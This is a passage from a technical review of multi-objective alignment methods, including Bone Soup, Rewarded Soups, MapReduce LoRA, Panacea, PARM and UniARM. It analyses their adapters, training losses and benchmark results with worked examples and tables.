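With m = 0.6 in the example, the model trained mostly on r₁ is at (1.8, −0.45) and the model trained mostly on r₂ is at (2.2, −0.71). For equal preferences, λ is (0.5, 0.5) and the merged model is at about (2, −0.58). Its value is −2.6006, almost exactly the optimum. Each model's position now reflects the sensitivities of both rewards, because training had to balance the two rewards.

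This accuracy at the centre has a cost at the extremes. A user who cares only about r₁ needs λ = (3, −2), which extrapolates far beyond the two trained models and lands at (1, 0.06) instead of (1, 1). The shortfalls from the best achievable weighted reward are:

| Method | All weight on r₁ | Equal weights | All weight on r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups, λ = α | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Bone Soup, m = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
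| Bone Soup, m = 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.0006 | 0.22 |

If the weights move in steps of 0.1, Bone Soup with m = 0.6 beats Rewarded Soups when the weight on r₂ is between 0.2 and 0.8, and loses at the other four settings. Large coefficients also magnify training errors. If the two models had independent errors of equal size, the (3, −2) combination would have a typical error about 3.6 times as large as either model's. Xie and colleagues therefore require one reward to dominate each mixture, since models that are too similar give poor control. To choose m, they train with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for 20% of the usual steps and compare hypervolumes.

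Bone Soup needs no more training runs than Rewarded Soups, but it is less modular. Adding an objective to Rewarded Soups requires training one new specialist, whereas Bone Soup adds the new reward to every mixture, so every model needs retraining.

### Bone Soup on three tasks

Xie and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B for dialogue and summarisation, and on the older T5-large for long-form question answering. Bone Soup had a higher hypervolume than Rewarded Soups in all six pairings of objectives:

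| Task | Objectives | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue | Helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Summarisation | Faithfulness, summary quality | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Question answering | Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | – | – | 0.35 |
| Question answering | Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | – | – | 0.86 |
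| Question answering | Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | – | – | 0.20 |

Rewards-in-Context had a better Pareto front than Bone Soup on summarisation. On question answering, Bone Soup's controllability score C was slightly lower than that of Rewarded Soups for completeness and relevance (0.98 against 1.00) and for factuality and completeness (0.93 against 0.98). The short trial runs selected m = 0.6 for all three question-answering pairs, but after full training this value gave the highest hypervolume for only one of them, though the differences between values of m were small.

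Bone Soup's gains probably have causes besides curvature, and more stable reinforcement learning may be one of them. In the two-parameter example, no method can beat Rewarded Soups for a user who cares about only one reward, because the specialist is already at that reward's maximum. In the question-answering experiments, however, extrapolating from Bone Soup's models produced better specialists than training on a single reward did. Training for factuality alone made the model drift quickly from its starting point and triggered an early stop. Training on mixtures was steadier and produced higher factuality scores, even though factuality had less weight.

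Bone Soup also pushes the merged parameters further from the starting model, by an amount chosen on validation data. This step improved the Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it may account for part of Bone Soup's lead on those two objectives.

Xie and colleagues checked the choice of matrix by trying eight others, each with a dominant reward in every column but less regular shares. All eight ranked above Rewarded Soups on all three question-answering pairs. The best had an average rank of 4.00 among the twelve methods and settings tested, close to the 3.67 of the matrix Bone Soup had selected. Training on some mixture seems to matter more than the exact proportions. The coefficients also matter, since keeping the mixture-trained models but setting λ = α gave results only slightly better than Rewarded Soups on two pairs, and worse on factuality and completeness. This is unsurprising,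 because with m = 0.6 a user who asks for factuality alone would get a model trained with 40% of the weight on completeness.

### Merging image generators

Rame and colleagues also tested weight averaging on an image generator, a 2.2-billion-parameter diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. They used two reward models for aesthetic quality: ava, trained on 250,000 rated images, and cafe, trained on 3,500 photographs and manga drawings. They generated 10,000 images. For each reward model, they kept the higher-scoring half and fine-tuned about 10% of the diffusion model's parameters on those images, giving higher-scoring ones more weight. They then scored 1,000 new images from each fine-tuned model.

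Averaging the two specialists gave a better front than joint training. Averages with 10% or 20% of the weight on the cafe specialist scored higher than the ava specialist on both rewards. But these two rewards measure similar things, and training for ava had already raised the cafe score. When the experimenters added a third reward for images that a detector classified as safe for work, joint training beat averaging. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so this reward worked against the other two.

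Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, used larger differences between objectives. They trained low-rank adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model, with three rewards. GenEval checks whether the image contains the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. PickScore predicts which images people prefer, and OCR measures how accurately the image reproduces requested text. Besides averaging the adapters once, as in Rewarded Soups, they tested a method that merges repeatedly:

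1. Train one adapter per reward for a limited number of steps.
2. Average the adapters and add the result to the base model.
3. Start new adapters from the updated base model and repeat.

With equal weights, the results were:

| Model | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| GenEval specialist | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.654 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.716 |
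| OCR specialist | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.934 |
| One average | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
| Four rounds of averaging | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 |
| Joint training | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 |

A single averaged model kept 44% of the GenEval specialist's gain over the base model, 31% of the PickScore specialist's and 61% of the OCR specialist's. Dilution is a simpler explanation for this loss than conflict between the objectives, since each adapter contributes at only a third of its strength and no specialist scored below the base model on any of the three rewards. Picking a specialist at random would give average scores of 0.79 on GenEval, 22.34 on PickScore and 0.77 on OCR. The averaged model matched this on GenEval, beat it on OCR and fell slightly short on PickScore, so linear mode connectivity held only approximately.

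Four rounds raised the shares to 88%, 49% and 97%, but used about twice as many training steps as one round. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues fixed the total number of steps and found that merging ten times instead of once improved GenEval by 11.8%, PickScore by 1.6% and OCR by 10.7%. Going from four merges to ten added little.

Joint training was slightly ahead of repeated merging on GenEval and OCR but well behind on PickScore. It scored each prompt only with the reward for its dataset, so it did not use PickScore on two-thirds of the training prompts. A second version, which added PickScore to the other two datasets, barely improved on the base model. On FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, repeated merging beat both versions of joint training on all three rewards. On both generators, it also scored higher than joint training on three reward models not used in training, which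 makes it less likely that the gains come only from exploiting the training rewards.

### Why merging often helps

Chen and colleagues offer a proof that repeated merging converges to the joint optimum, but it includes a claim that is false in general. They treat each round of training as maximising one reward minus a penalty, (1/2η) times the squared distance from the last merged model. A larger η lets the separately trained models move further before the next merge. The false claim is that merging stops changing the model exactly where the average reward is at a stationary point.

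Bone Soup's example is a counterexample. If η is 1/8, the largest value that the proof allows for these rewards, and training starts at the true optimum, (2, −0.6), then training for r₁ moves y to −0.28 and training for r₂ moves it to −0.8. The merged value is −0.54. Further rounds move y to about −0.43, where it stays. The average reward there is −2.67, much better than the −3.5 from averaging fully trained specialists once, but still below −2.6.

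The benefit comes from merging the specialists before they move far from the current model. A smaller η brings the final position closer to the optimum, because each specialist's step then depends on how steep its reward is at the current model. If every specialist trained to its own maximum in each round, the result would be (2, 0) after any number of rounds. This fits the finding that more frequent merges help when the total amount of training is fixed.

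Repeated merging also narrows the range of behaviour that a user can select. After the first round on Stable Diffusion, the OCR score was 0.934 with all the weight on OCR and 0.658 with all of it on GenEval. After the third round, the corresponding scores were 0.954 and 0.854. Users who prioritise GenEval therefore get much better text, but changing the weighting has less effect. For PickScore alone, the first-round specialist is slightly better, with a score of 23.36 compared with 23.24 in the third round.

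In video generation, merging produced a model that outscored models trained on a single objective, even on that objective. Chen and colleagues trained adapters for HunyuanVideo on visual quality and motion quality, and scored four videos for each of 1,024 prompts. The visual specialist scored 4.37 on visual quality, and the motion specialist scored 1.66 on motion quality. After three rounds of merging, the merged model scored 4.81 and 1.81. It had more than twice as many training steps per reward as the specialists, which may explain some of its lead. Training for visual quality alone also raised motion quality from 0.95 to 1.20, and training for motion quality alone raised visual quality from 3.25 to 3.80.

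## Shared and objective-specific parameters in one reward model

Merging methods train several models and then blend them. Developers can instead train a single model that takes the preference vector α as an input, and vary α throughout training. Most of the model's parameters stay the same for every user, while a small number change with α. Lin and colleagues built PARM this way. One part of its adapter is the same for every preference vector, and the other changes with α. They intended the first part to learn features that all the objectives share and the second to learn features specific to each objective.

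### Panacea's adapter

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, had already split an adapter in this way, though they were training a language model rather than a reward model. Their adapter, SVD-LoRA, takes its form from singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices. Each simple matrix is the product of one column and one row, and a number called a singular value sets its strength. The adapted weight matrix is

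W = W₀ + (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_ru_rv_rᵀ) + s(α₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + α_kp_kq_kᵀ)

Training determines everything on the right-hand side except W₀ and α. The first bracket is the same for every user. The second has one term per objective, scaled by the user's weight on that objective. Zhong and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that the first bracket captures shared features and the second captures what is specific to each dimension.

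Each weight matrix has its own scale s. The learned strengths σ were commonly between 0.00001 and 0.01, so unscaled preference weights could have dominated them. Results were much worse at every fixed value of s the experimenters tried.

Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with Rewarded Soups on helpfulness and harmlessness. With reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Panacea's hypervolume was 915 and that of Rewarded Soups was 517. With DPO, where the scores measured how accurately each model predicted preferences, the hypervolumes were 0.322 and 0.319. With reinforcement learning, Panacea also produced a better front than 11 models trained separately, one for each preference vector. They suggest that learning about one dimension helped with the other. Imperfect training of the 11 models could also explain the result, just as imperfect training could explain MOD's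 lead over joint training.

On a task with ten objectives, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12, against 0.01 for Rewarded Soups. Hypervolume multiplies the gains on all the axes, so an improvement of only 28% on each of the ten would be enough to produce this difference.

Panacea also comes with a proof that it recovers the whole Pareto front, but the proof assumes that the adapter can maximize the combined objective for every α. It is unclear whether one simple matrix per objective is flexible enough for that.

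### PARM's adapter

PARM gives the part that depends on α more freedom. Its adapted weights are

θ(α) = θ₀ + s(B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(α)A₂)

Here θ₀ is an m × n weight matrix of the original model, and s is a fixed scale. A₁ turns the layer's input into r₁ numbers, W₁ mixes those numbers, and B₁ turns the mixture into a change in the layer's output. The second term works the same way with r₂ numbers, but its mixing matrix depends on the preference vector. Lin and colleagues call this adapter PBLoRA, for preference-aware bilinear low-rank adaptation, and set both r₁ and r₂ to 4.

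A linear layer produces the second mixing matrix from α:

W₂(α) = α₁M₁ + … + α_kM_k

Each M_i is a 4 × 4 matrix learned for objective i. Suppose one entry is 2 in the helpfulness matrix and −1 in the harmlessness matrix. With equal weights, the combined entry is 0.5. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, it is 1.7. SVD-LoRA is the special case in which W₁ and W₂(α) are both diagonal and the diagonal entries of W₂(α) are the scaled preference weights.

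PARM's adapter has the 65,536 trainable parameters of an ordinary rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, plus 16 for W₁ and 16 for each objective. The steering model in the safety experiments has 32 layers, and the adapter changes three matrices in each, so each objective has 1,536 parameters of its own out of about 6.3 million. B₂ and A₂ are the same for every α, so the term meant for objective-specific features has very few parameters that belong to a single objective.

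### Training and generation

Each training step works as follows:

1. The system draws a preference vector α at random and computes θ(α).
2. For each objective, it draws a batch of answer pairs that carry labels for that objective.
3. It computes the usual ARM loss on each batch.
4. It multiplies each loss by the objective's weight, adds the results, and updates the adapter.

To generate text for a user, the system computes θ(α) once from the user's preference vector. This single ARM then steers the base model in the usual way, whereas GenARM would need k reward models.

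Lin and colleagues note that the best solution for each α is Pareto-optimal. The objectives here are the losses, which measure how well the model predicts annotators' choices, so the generated answers may not have Pareto-optimal scores.

Adding losses also leads to a different compromise from adding rewards. Suppose annotators prefer answer A for helpfulness 90% of the time and answer B for harmlessness 99% of the time. Perfectly trained separate reward models would put A ahead by 2.2 on helpfulness and behind by 4.6 on harmlessness. GenARM adds these rewards, and with weights of one half each, A ends up behind by 1.2, which corresponds to a 23% chance of being preferred. With the same weights, PARM's loss is lowest when the model's predicted chance for A is 45.5%, the average of 90% and 1%, which puts A behind by only 0.18.

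Near-unanimous judgements therefore count for less in PARM than in a weighted sum of rewards, so PARM and GenARM would differ even if both were trained perfectly. This might be an advantage when one reward has a much wider range than another only because its annotators agreed more often. But a user who treats the weights as exchange rates between rewards would want the compromise given by the weighted sum.

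### A straight line between jointly trained corners

Let θ_i be the adapted weights when all the preference weight is on objective i. Because the weights sum to one, PARM's formula is the same as

θ(α) = α₁θ₁ + … + α_kθ_k

This is weight averaging, exactly as in Rewarded Soups with λ = α. With two objectives, the parameters move along a straight line from one corner setting to the other as the user's priorities change. Rewarded Soups trains each corner for its own objective and relies on the points in between being good. PARM instead trains on preference vectors drawn from the whole range, so the corners end up wherever the average loss along the line is lowest.

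The two-parameter example from *Bone Soups*, with separately trained specialists at (1, 1) and (3, −1), illustrates the effect. If we instead choose the corners that give the best average result over all weightings, they are at about (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18). The shortfalls from the best achievable weighted reward are:

| Corners | All weight on r₁ | Equal weights | All weight on r₂ | Average over all weightings |
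|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Trained together | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Joint training reduces the average shortfall by about 90%, but users who care about only one reward do worse. The three shortfalls are close to those of Bone Soup with m = 0.8, which is reasonable because that method also trains on mixtures. Some error remains in the middle because the best value of y follows a curve as the weights change, which a straight line cannot match everywhere.

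A language model's losses are not quadratic, so these numbers won't apply to PARM. But the example suggests that PARM's corner settings need not be the best possible reward models for single objectives, even though they appear specialized for them.

### What the third matrix adds

Lin and colleagues argue that a product of three matrices, BWA, is more expressive than LoRA's product of two, BA. If B and A both have rank r, multiplying each column of B by each row of A gives r² matrices, which they prove are linearly independent. BWA can combine all r² matrices in any proportions, with the entries of W as the coefficients, while BA uses only the r matrices that come from matching columns and rows.

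For any single preference vector, however, the extra matrix W does not expand what the adapter can represent. BWA equals (BW)A, and BW has the same dimensions as B, so an ordinary adapter could learn BW as its first matrix and produce the same model. Both forms can represent exactly the m × n matrices of rank r or less.

The theorem becomes relevant when B and A stay fixed and only W changes. PARM can then adapt to a different user's preferences by changing the 16 numbers in W₂(α) for each weight matrix, whereas replacing B₂ and A₂ in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer would change 32,768 numbers. A separate ordinary adapter of the same rank for each preference vector would be at least as expressive, but it would need far more storage and training.

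Even this freedom is narrower than "r² directions" suggests, because with two objectives W₂(α) always lies on the line between M₁ and M₂, however large r is. PARM improves on SVD-LoRA because training can choose that line freely. The change between PARM's two corner settings is proportional to B₂(M₁ − M₂)A₂, which has rank up to 4, while the corresponding change in SVD-LoRA, s(p₁q₁ᵀ − p₂q₂ᵀ), has rank at most 2.

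### PARM against GenARM

Lin and colleagues compared PARM with methods that train a separate model for each objective. MOD-w2s is a version of MOD that uses small DPO-trained models to steer a larger one.

| Task and base model | Method | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Alpaca-7B | Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| | MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| | GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| | PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |
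| Safety, Alpaca-65B | MOD-w2s | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| | GenARM | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| | PARM | 121.73 | 3.46 |
| Helpful assistant, Llama-2-7B-Chat | MOD-w2s | 42.92 | 0.92 |
| | GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 |
| | PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 |

PARM had the best result on both measures in all three experiments. Its hypervolume was 14% higher than GenARM's on the first task. It was 6% higher with the 65-billion-parameter base model, which the same 7-billion-parameter PARM steered without further training. On the three-objective assistant task, it was 85% higher, equivalent to a gain of about 23% on each axis.

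In one example, the model's answers become milder as the weight on harmlessness rises. The prompt asks for a good way to embarrass someone publicly. With all the weight on helpfulness, PARM steers the model to suggest posting humiliating photos. A harmlessness weight of 0.4 has little visible effect, and the answer still recommends spreading a humiliating nickname. At 0.7, the answer opens with a warning but goes on to list some methods, and at 1.0 it lists things to avoid and recommends kindness.

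PARM is also faster than GenARM, though by less than the claimed factor of k. With three objectives on the assistant task, generating 512 tokens took 39.0 seconds with PARM and 48.4 with GenARM, a ratio of 1.24. Both methods have to run the 7-billion-parameter base model, and the reward models had only 1.1 billion parameters each. When Xie and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models with a 13-billion-parameter base for the UniARM paper, GenARM took 2.1 times as long as PARM.

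In the safety comparison, PARM trained for two passes through the data, while GenARM, MOD and Rewarded Soups trained for one. An extra pass probably changes both how accurate a reward model is and how strongly it steers generation. With β_r at 0.01, a reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of being preferred only if it assigns that answer a log-probability 85 higher than the other's. Two passes are unlikely to produce a gap that large, but each pass probably widens the gap. All the methods used β = 1 during generation, so a wider gap means stronger steering.

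Stronger steering would especially raise MIP if it moved the harmlessness scores, which have a much wider range than the other scores in Lin and colleagues' plots. Giving GenARM a second pass or a smaller β would have tested whether stronger steering explains the gap. PARM also beat GenARM in the UniARM paper's rerun, by 108.95 to 97.68 on hypervolume and 2.75 to 1.78 on MIP, but their training differed in the same way.

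The assistant experiment is better evidence for PARM. In it, every method made one training pass with the same learning rate and batch size, so the extra pass cannot explain PARM's lead in hypervolume, which was also larger. However, the reward models were very small, and there was only one such experiment.

### Is separate training the problem?

Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's weaker results to separate training. Each ARM learns without reference to the other objectives, so the rewards may conflict when GenARM adds them. But in their own results on the first safety task, MOD and Rewarded Soups had a higher MIP than GenARM, even though they also train a separate model for each objective. MOD scored 2.15, much closer to PARM's 2.59 than to GenARM's 0.80, so something other than separate training must account for most of GenARM's low score on that measure.

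The corner settings, where all the weight is on one objective, would provide a cleaner test because GenARM then uses a single ARM, with no other ARM to conflict with. If PARM outperforms GenARM there too, the likely cause is better or longer training rather than better handling of interactions. Hypervolume and MIP combine the corners with all the other settings, so neither measure can separate the two explanations.

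*MAVIS* provides some evidence that separate models can do well. Its separate value models reached a better Pareto front than PARM's on 100 safety prompts. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing parameters, because MAVIS repeatedly generates new answers with the steered model and retrains on them, whereas PARM learns from a fixed set of pairs. MAVIS is also easier to extend, because a new objective needs only a new value model, while PARM has to be retrained.

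Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, argue that combining the objectives into one signal can hide conflicts between them, a different criticism that applies to both GenARM and PARM. Their method, CAGE, needs one token-level reward per objective, which they obtain from PARM's corner settings. CAGE treats the objectives as players in a game. Each player chooses how much of its reward to apply at every token, taking into account what the others apply and how the base model will respond.

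Despite the criticism, the outcome of this game still follows a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues prove that it maximises the weighted rewards minus two penalties for moving away from the base model, both proportional to the number of objectives. If the weighted rewards stay the same, adding objectives therefore keeps the model closer to the base model. CAGE changes how far the model moves for a given set of weights, but it does not represent a user who values safety more or less depending on how helpful the answer is.

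### Removing the shared part

To test the adapter's design, Lin and colleagues trained three versions of similar size on the safety task:

| Adapter | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-LoRA, rank 8 | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| Preference-aware part only (r₁ = 0, r₂ = 8) | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| Both parts (r₁ = 4, r₂ = 4) | 113.38 | 2.59 |

In their slides, they conclude that combining the two parts helps. The last two rows support this, since reserving half the rank for a shared part raised both measures by about 9%. The size of the benefit is less certain because the results have no error ranges, and the full version's hypervolume fell by 4.4, about half the gap between the two rows, when Xie and colleagues reran it with a shorter maximum answer length.

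SVD-LoRA also has a shared part but did worst, so a shared part is not enough on its own. With a total rank of 8 and two objectives, only two of its eight components depend on α. Its low MIP may reflect how little the weights can change between users.

The result for the preference-aware version is surprising because that version can represent everything the full version can. It would match the full version if every objective's 8 × 8 matrix had W₁ as its upper-left block, the objective's own 4 × 4 matrix as its lower-right block, and zeros elsewhere. Since the preference weights sum to one, the upper-left block would remain W₁ for every α. The split therefore restricts the adapter, so the split's advantage must come from its effect on training. It may make good settings easier to find or reduce overfitting to the 8,000 training items.

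SVD-LoRA trains on all the objectives together, but its hypervolume is only 2.5 higher than GenARM's. PARM's total lead over GenARM is 14.0, so most of it appears only with the more flexible adapter and the split. If separate training were GenARM's main weakness, joint training with SVD-LoRA would probably have closed more of the gap. On MIP, however, SVD-LoRA scored twice as high as GenARM in the original experiment, though slightly below GenARM's score in the later rerun.

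None of these scores show what the two parts have learned. Lin and colleagues call the shared part "preference-agnostic", which means only that its parameters do not change with α. The loss does not require those parameters to be useful for every objective, so B₁W₁A₁ could mostly detect dangerous requests, which matters far more for harmlessness than for helpfulness.

The part that depends on α can likewise contain shared features. If an entry is 5 in the helpfulness matrix and 3 in the harmlessness matrix, it is between 3 and 5 for every user, so most of its effect is the same whatever the user asks for. Researchers could look for such features by switching off one part of a trained PARM and rescoring its answers, or by examining its internal signals. The ablation instead trained a new adapter for each row and compared the final scores.

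## Feature entanglement as an explanation of misalignment

Xie and colleagues built UniARM to fix what they see as a fault in PARM's two-part adapter. In their view, PARM's answers miss the requested balance because of *feature entanglement*. A feature here is an internal signal, for example one that gets stronger when a text discusses a crime. Their argument runs as follows:

1. PARM's shared part doesn't learn everything the objectives have in common, and it picks up features that matter for only one of them.
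2. The part that depends on the preference vector α doesn't isolate what is specific to each objective.
3. Shared and objective-specific features therefore mix, as do the features of different objectives, and the answers miss the trade-off that the user asked for.
4. A reward model that extracts one set of shared features, and then adjusts them to suit the user, avoids the problem.

Xie and colleagues call this entanglement "potential" in the paper's introduction but "commonly observed in PARM" in its results section. They do not observe it directly in any experiment, but infer it from PARM's lower scores and from two sets of sample answers.

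They also describe PARM as having a separate feature-extraction module for each preference, which is not quite right because only its 4 × 4 mixing matrices differ between objectives.

### Evidence from video recognition

The introduction cites one source for the claim that both parts of the adapter fall short, a study of recognising human actions in video titled *Separating Shared and Domain-Specific LoRAs for Multi-Domain Learning*. Takama, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on three video collections, using one low-rank adapter that learned from all the videos and a separate adapter for each collection that learned only from that collection.

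Takama and colleagues say it is unclear whether such adapters divide the information as intended. In the extreme case, they say, the shared adapter might learn everything and the specific ones might do nothing. They forced the adapters apart and measured the effect on accuracy, but they did not test what each adapter had learned.

To do this, they split the possible outputs of each pre-trained weight matrix W into two sets of directions. One set accounts for 95% of the matrix's strength (the sum of its squared singular values), and the other set contains the rest. The layer then computes

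h = Wx + P_m ΔW x + P_n ΔW_i x

P_m confines the shared adapter ΔW to the strong directions, and P_n confines the adapter for collection i to the weak ones. In one layer, this gave 166 directions to the shared adapter and 602 to the specific adapters. An optional extra loss also pushed the specific adapters away from each other. Takama and colleagues tried all this in two designs, one with specific adapters only near the output and one with them in every layer:

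| Specific adapters | Separation | UCF101 | Kinetics400 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the output | None | 92.69 | 58.10 | 66.05 |
| | Shared from specific | 92.88 | 57.81 | 66.05 |
| | Also from each other | 91.74 | 57.77 | 66.45 |
| Every layer | None | 90.52 | 61.05 | 64.01 |
| | Shared from specific | 90.39 | 58.32 | 62.30 |
| | Also from each other | 91.31 | 57.97 | 63.16 |

Accuracy was higher with the adapters separated than without separation in three of the twelve cases, the same in one and lower in eight. The largest gain was 0.8 points and the largest loss was 3.1. If entanglement between adapters were a serious problem here, separating them should have helped more often. However, the constraints used to separate the adapters also limit what each one can learn, which could have cancelled out a benefit.

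The video study may also have little bearing on PARM. In the study, each video belongs to one collection and only that collection's adapter trains on it, whereas both parts of PARM train on the data for every objective. The study raises a reasonable question about two-part adapters, but it is not evidence that PARM's parts fail.

### How UniARM adjusts shared features

UniARM's adapter is called MoSLoRA, for preference-modulated and shared low-rank adaptation. It works as follows:

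1. Each objective has a one-sentence description. The one for humour is "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The reward model's embedding layer, which normally turns words into vectors, turns the description of objective i into a vector o_i.
2. The user's weights blend these vectors into one: o′ = α₁o₁ + … + α_ko_k.
3. The adapter turns o′ into a scale γ = B₂W_γA₂o′ and a shift η = B₂W_ηA₂o′.
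4. The layer computes shared features from its input h, using the original weights W₀ and a low-rank change: h′ = (W₀ + B₁W₁A₁)h.
5. The scale and shift adjust these features: h̃ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If h′ is (2, 1), γ is (0.5, −0.2) and η is (0, 0.3), the first feature becomes 1.5 × 2 + 0 = 3 and the second becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 = 1.1, so h̃ is (3, 1.1).

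The scale and shift depend on the user's weights but not on the prompt, so the system can compute them once and build them into the layer. As a result, UniARM runs as fast as PARM, taking 8.69 seconds to generate 128 tokens in the assistant experiment, where both adapters have 6.29 million trainable parameters.

Xie and colleagues contrast this design with PARM's, which linearly combines matrices according to α. But every step from α to γ and η in UniARM is also linear. With two objectives, both adapters therefore move along a straight line between jointly trained endpoints, though they differ in which endpoints they can reach.

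The claim that UniARM has no independent parameters for each objective also needs qualifying. With two objectives, here helpfulness and harmlessness, the user's weights control four vectors per layer, a scale and a shift for each objective. B₂ has four columns, so training can put one of these vectors in each column. The adapter can then represent any four vectors, provided that neither description's embedding is a multiple of the other's. In the safety experiments, UniARM could therefore treat the objectives as separately as a model that stores a scale and a shift for each one.

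### Does this design prevent mixing?

UniARM can't mix a shared module with an objective-specific one, because it has no module that extracts objective-specific features from the text. Any signal that matters only for harmlessness must be in h′, since the scale and shift don't depend on the text. Xie and colleagues count it as a fault when PARM's shared part picks up such signals, but UniARM could not work without them.

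Scaling also works best when different entries of h′ carry the signals for different objectives. Suppose a layer has two outputs, u + v and u − v, where u is a signal about helpfulness and v is a signal about harmlessness. To double the harmlessness signal without changing the helpfulness signal, the outputs would have to become u + 2v and u − 2v. No fixed scale and shift can do this, because the second output has to go from 0 to −1 when u and v are both 1, but from 0 to −2 when they are both 2.

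A low-rank change like PARM's can compute v as half the difference between the two outputs, then add it to the first and subtract it from the second. So when one layer's outputs mix the signals for two objectives, PARM's adapter is better suited to separating them than UniARM is. UniARM might overcome this limitation by learning a better h′ or by using other layers, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

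### A loss for the overall preference

Xie and colleagues also changed the training. PARM learns from each objective's labels separately, while UniARM minimises

α₁ℓ₁ + … + α_kℓ_k + λℓ_α

ℓ_i is the usual loss on pairs labeled for objective i. The extra term ℓ_α is the same loss on pairs labeled by which answer has the higher weighted score under the current preference vector. The coefficient λ was 0.5 in the safety experiments and 0.2 in the assistant experiment.

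To see what the extra term does, suppose answer A beats answer B by 2 points on helpfulness and loses by 6 on harmlessness. B has the higher weighted score when the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and A has the higher one when they are 0.8 and 0.2. If the model fits its training labels perfectly, the chance it gives A of being preferred is:

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Separate losses only | With the extra loss (λ = 0.5) |
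|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 70% | 47% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 80% | 87% |

With separate losses, the model favours A both times, even though B is the better answer for the first user. The extra loss corrects this and makes the model more sensitive to α near the point where the best answer changes.

Xie and colleagues describe the extra loss as a regulariser that keeps the model from overfitting to individual objectives. A simpler reason to expect it to help is that the new labels come from weighted reward-model scores, which are very close to what MIP measures.

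### Results and ablation

UniARM had the best result on both measures in all three experiments:

| Task and base model | Method | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Alpaca-7B | GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| | PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| | UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 |
| Safety, Alpaca-65B | GenARM | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| | PARM | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| | UniARM | 131.81 | 3.76 |
| Helpful assistant, Tulu-2-13B | GenARM | 97.37 | 1.07 |
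| | PARM | 119.16 | 1.21 |
| | UniARM | 125.62 | 1.34 |

UniARM's lead over PARM was largest in the first experiment, at 18.5% on hypervolume and 30.2% on MIP. With the 65-billion-parameter base model, the lead was 9.1% on hypervolume and 6.8% on MIP, and on the assistant task it was 5.4% and 10.7%. A 5.4% gain in hypervolume across three objectives is equivalent to a gain of less than 2% on each axis.

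The ablation on the first task separates the adapter from the extra loss:

| Adapter | Extra loss | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARM's | No | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| MoSLoRA, modulation only (r₁ = 0, r₂ = 8) | No | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| MoSLoRA, both parts (r₁ = 4, r₂ = 4) | No | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| MoSLoRA, both parts (r₁ = 4, r₂ = 4) | Yes | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The new adapter accounts for 72% of the gain in hypervolume and 58% of the gain in MIP, and the extra loss accounts for the rest. PARM and UniARM used the same number of training passes, learning rate, batch size and adapter ranks here. The comparison between their adapters is therefore fairer than the one between PARM and GenARM, and is good evidence that MoSLoRA works better than PARM's adapter on this task.

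The comparison lacks a run of PARM's adapter with the extra loss, which might have helped PARM as much as it helped UniARM, or more. Until someone tries this, the 18.5% lead reflects both UniARM's adapter and the extra loss, and 13.4% is the better estimate of what the adapter contributes.

Removing the shared part lowered MoSLoRA's hypervolume by 19%, but lowered PARM's by only 8% in Lin and colleagues' ablation. The difference makes sense because the rest of PARM's adapter can still extract new features from the text, whereas MoSLoRA's modulation can only rescale and shift features that the original model already computes. This fits the point that UniARM relies on its shared part for the information each objective needs.

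### Flexibility as a rival explanation

The PARM and UniARM adapters have about the same number of parameters, but UniARM's can make changes of much higher rank. When the user's weight moves from helpfulness to harmlessness, PARM changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank 4 at most, so the layer's output can change only by combinations of four fixed directions. UniARM changes the matrix by diag(γ₁ − γ₂)W′, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the scales for the two objectives and W′ is the shared weight matrix. This multiplies each row of W′ by its own number, which can change every output of the layer independently, so the change can have a rank of up to 4,096.

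UniARM has a different limitation, since it can only rescale and shift the layer's outputs and can't recombine them. But it can change much more of the layer for each user, which may be why it follows the preference weights better, whether or not PARM's features were mixed.

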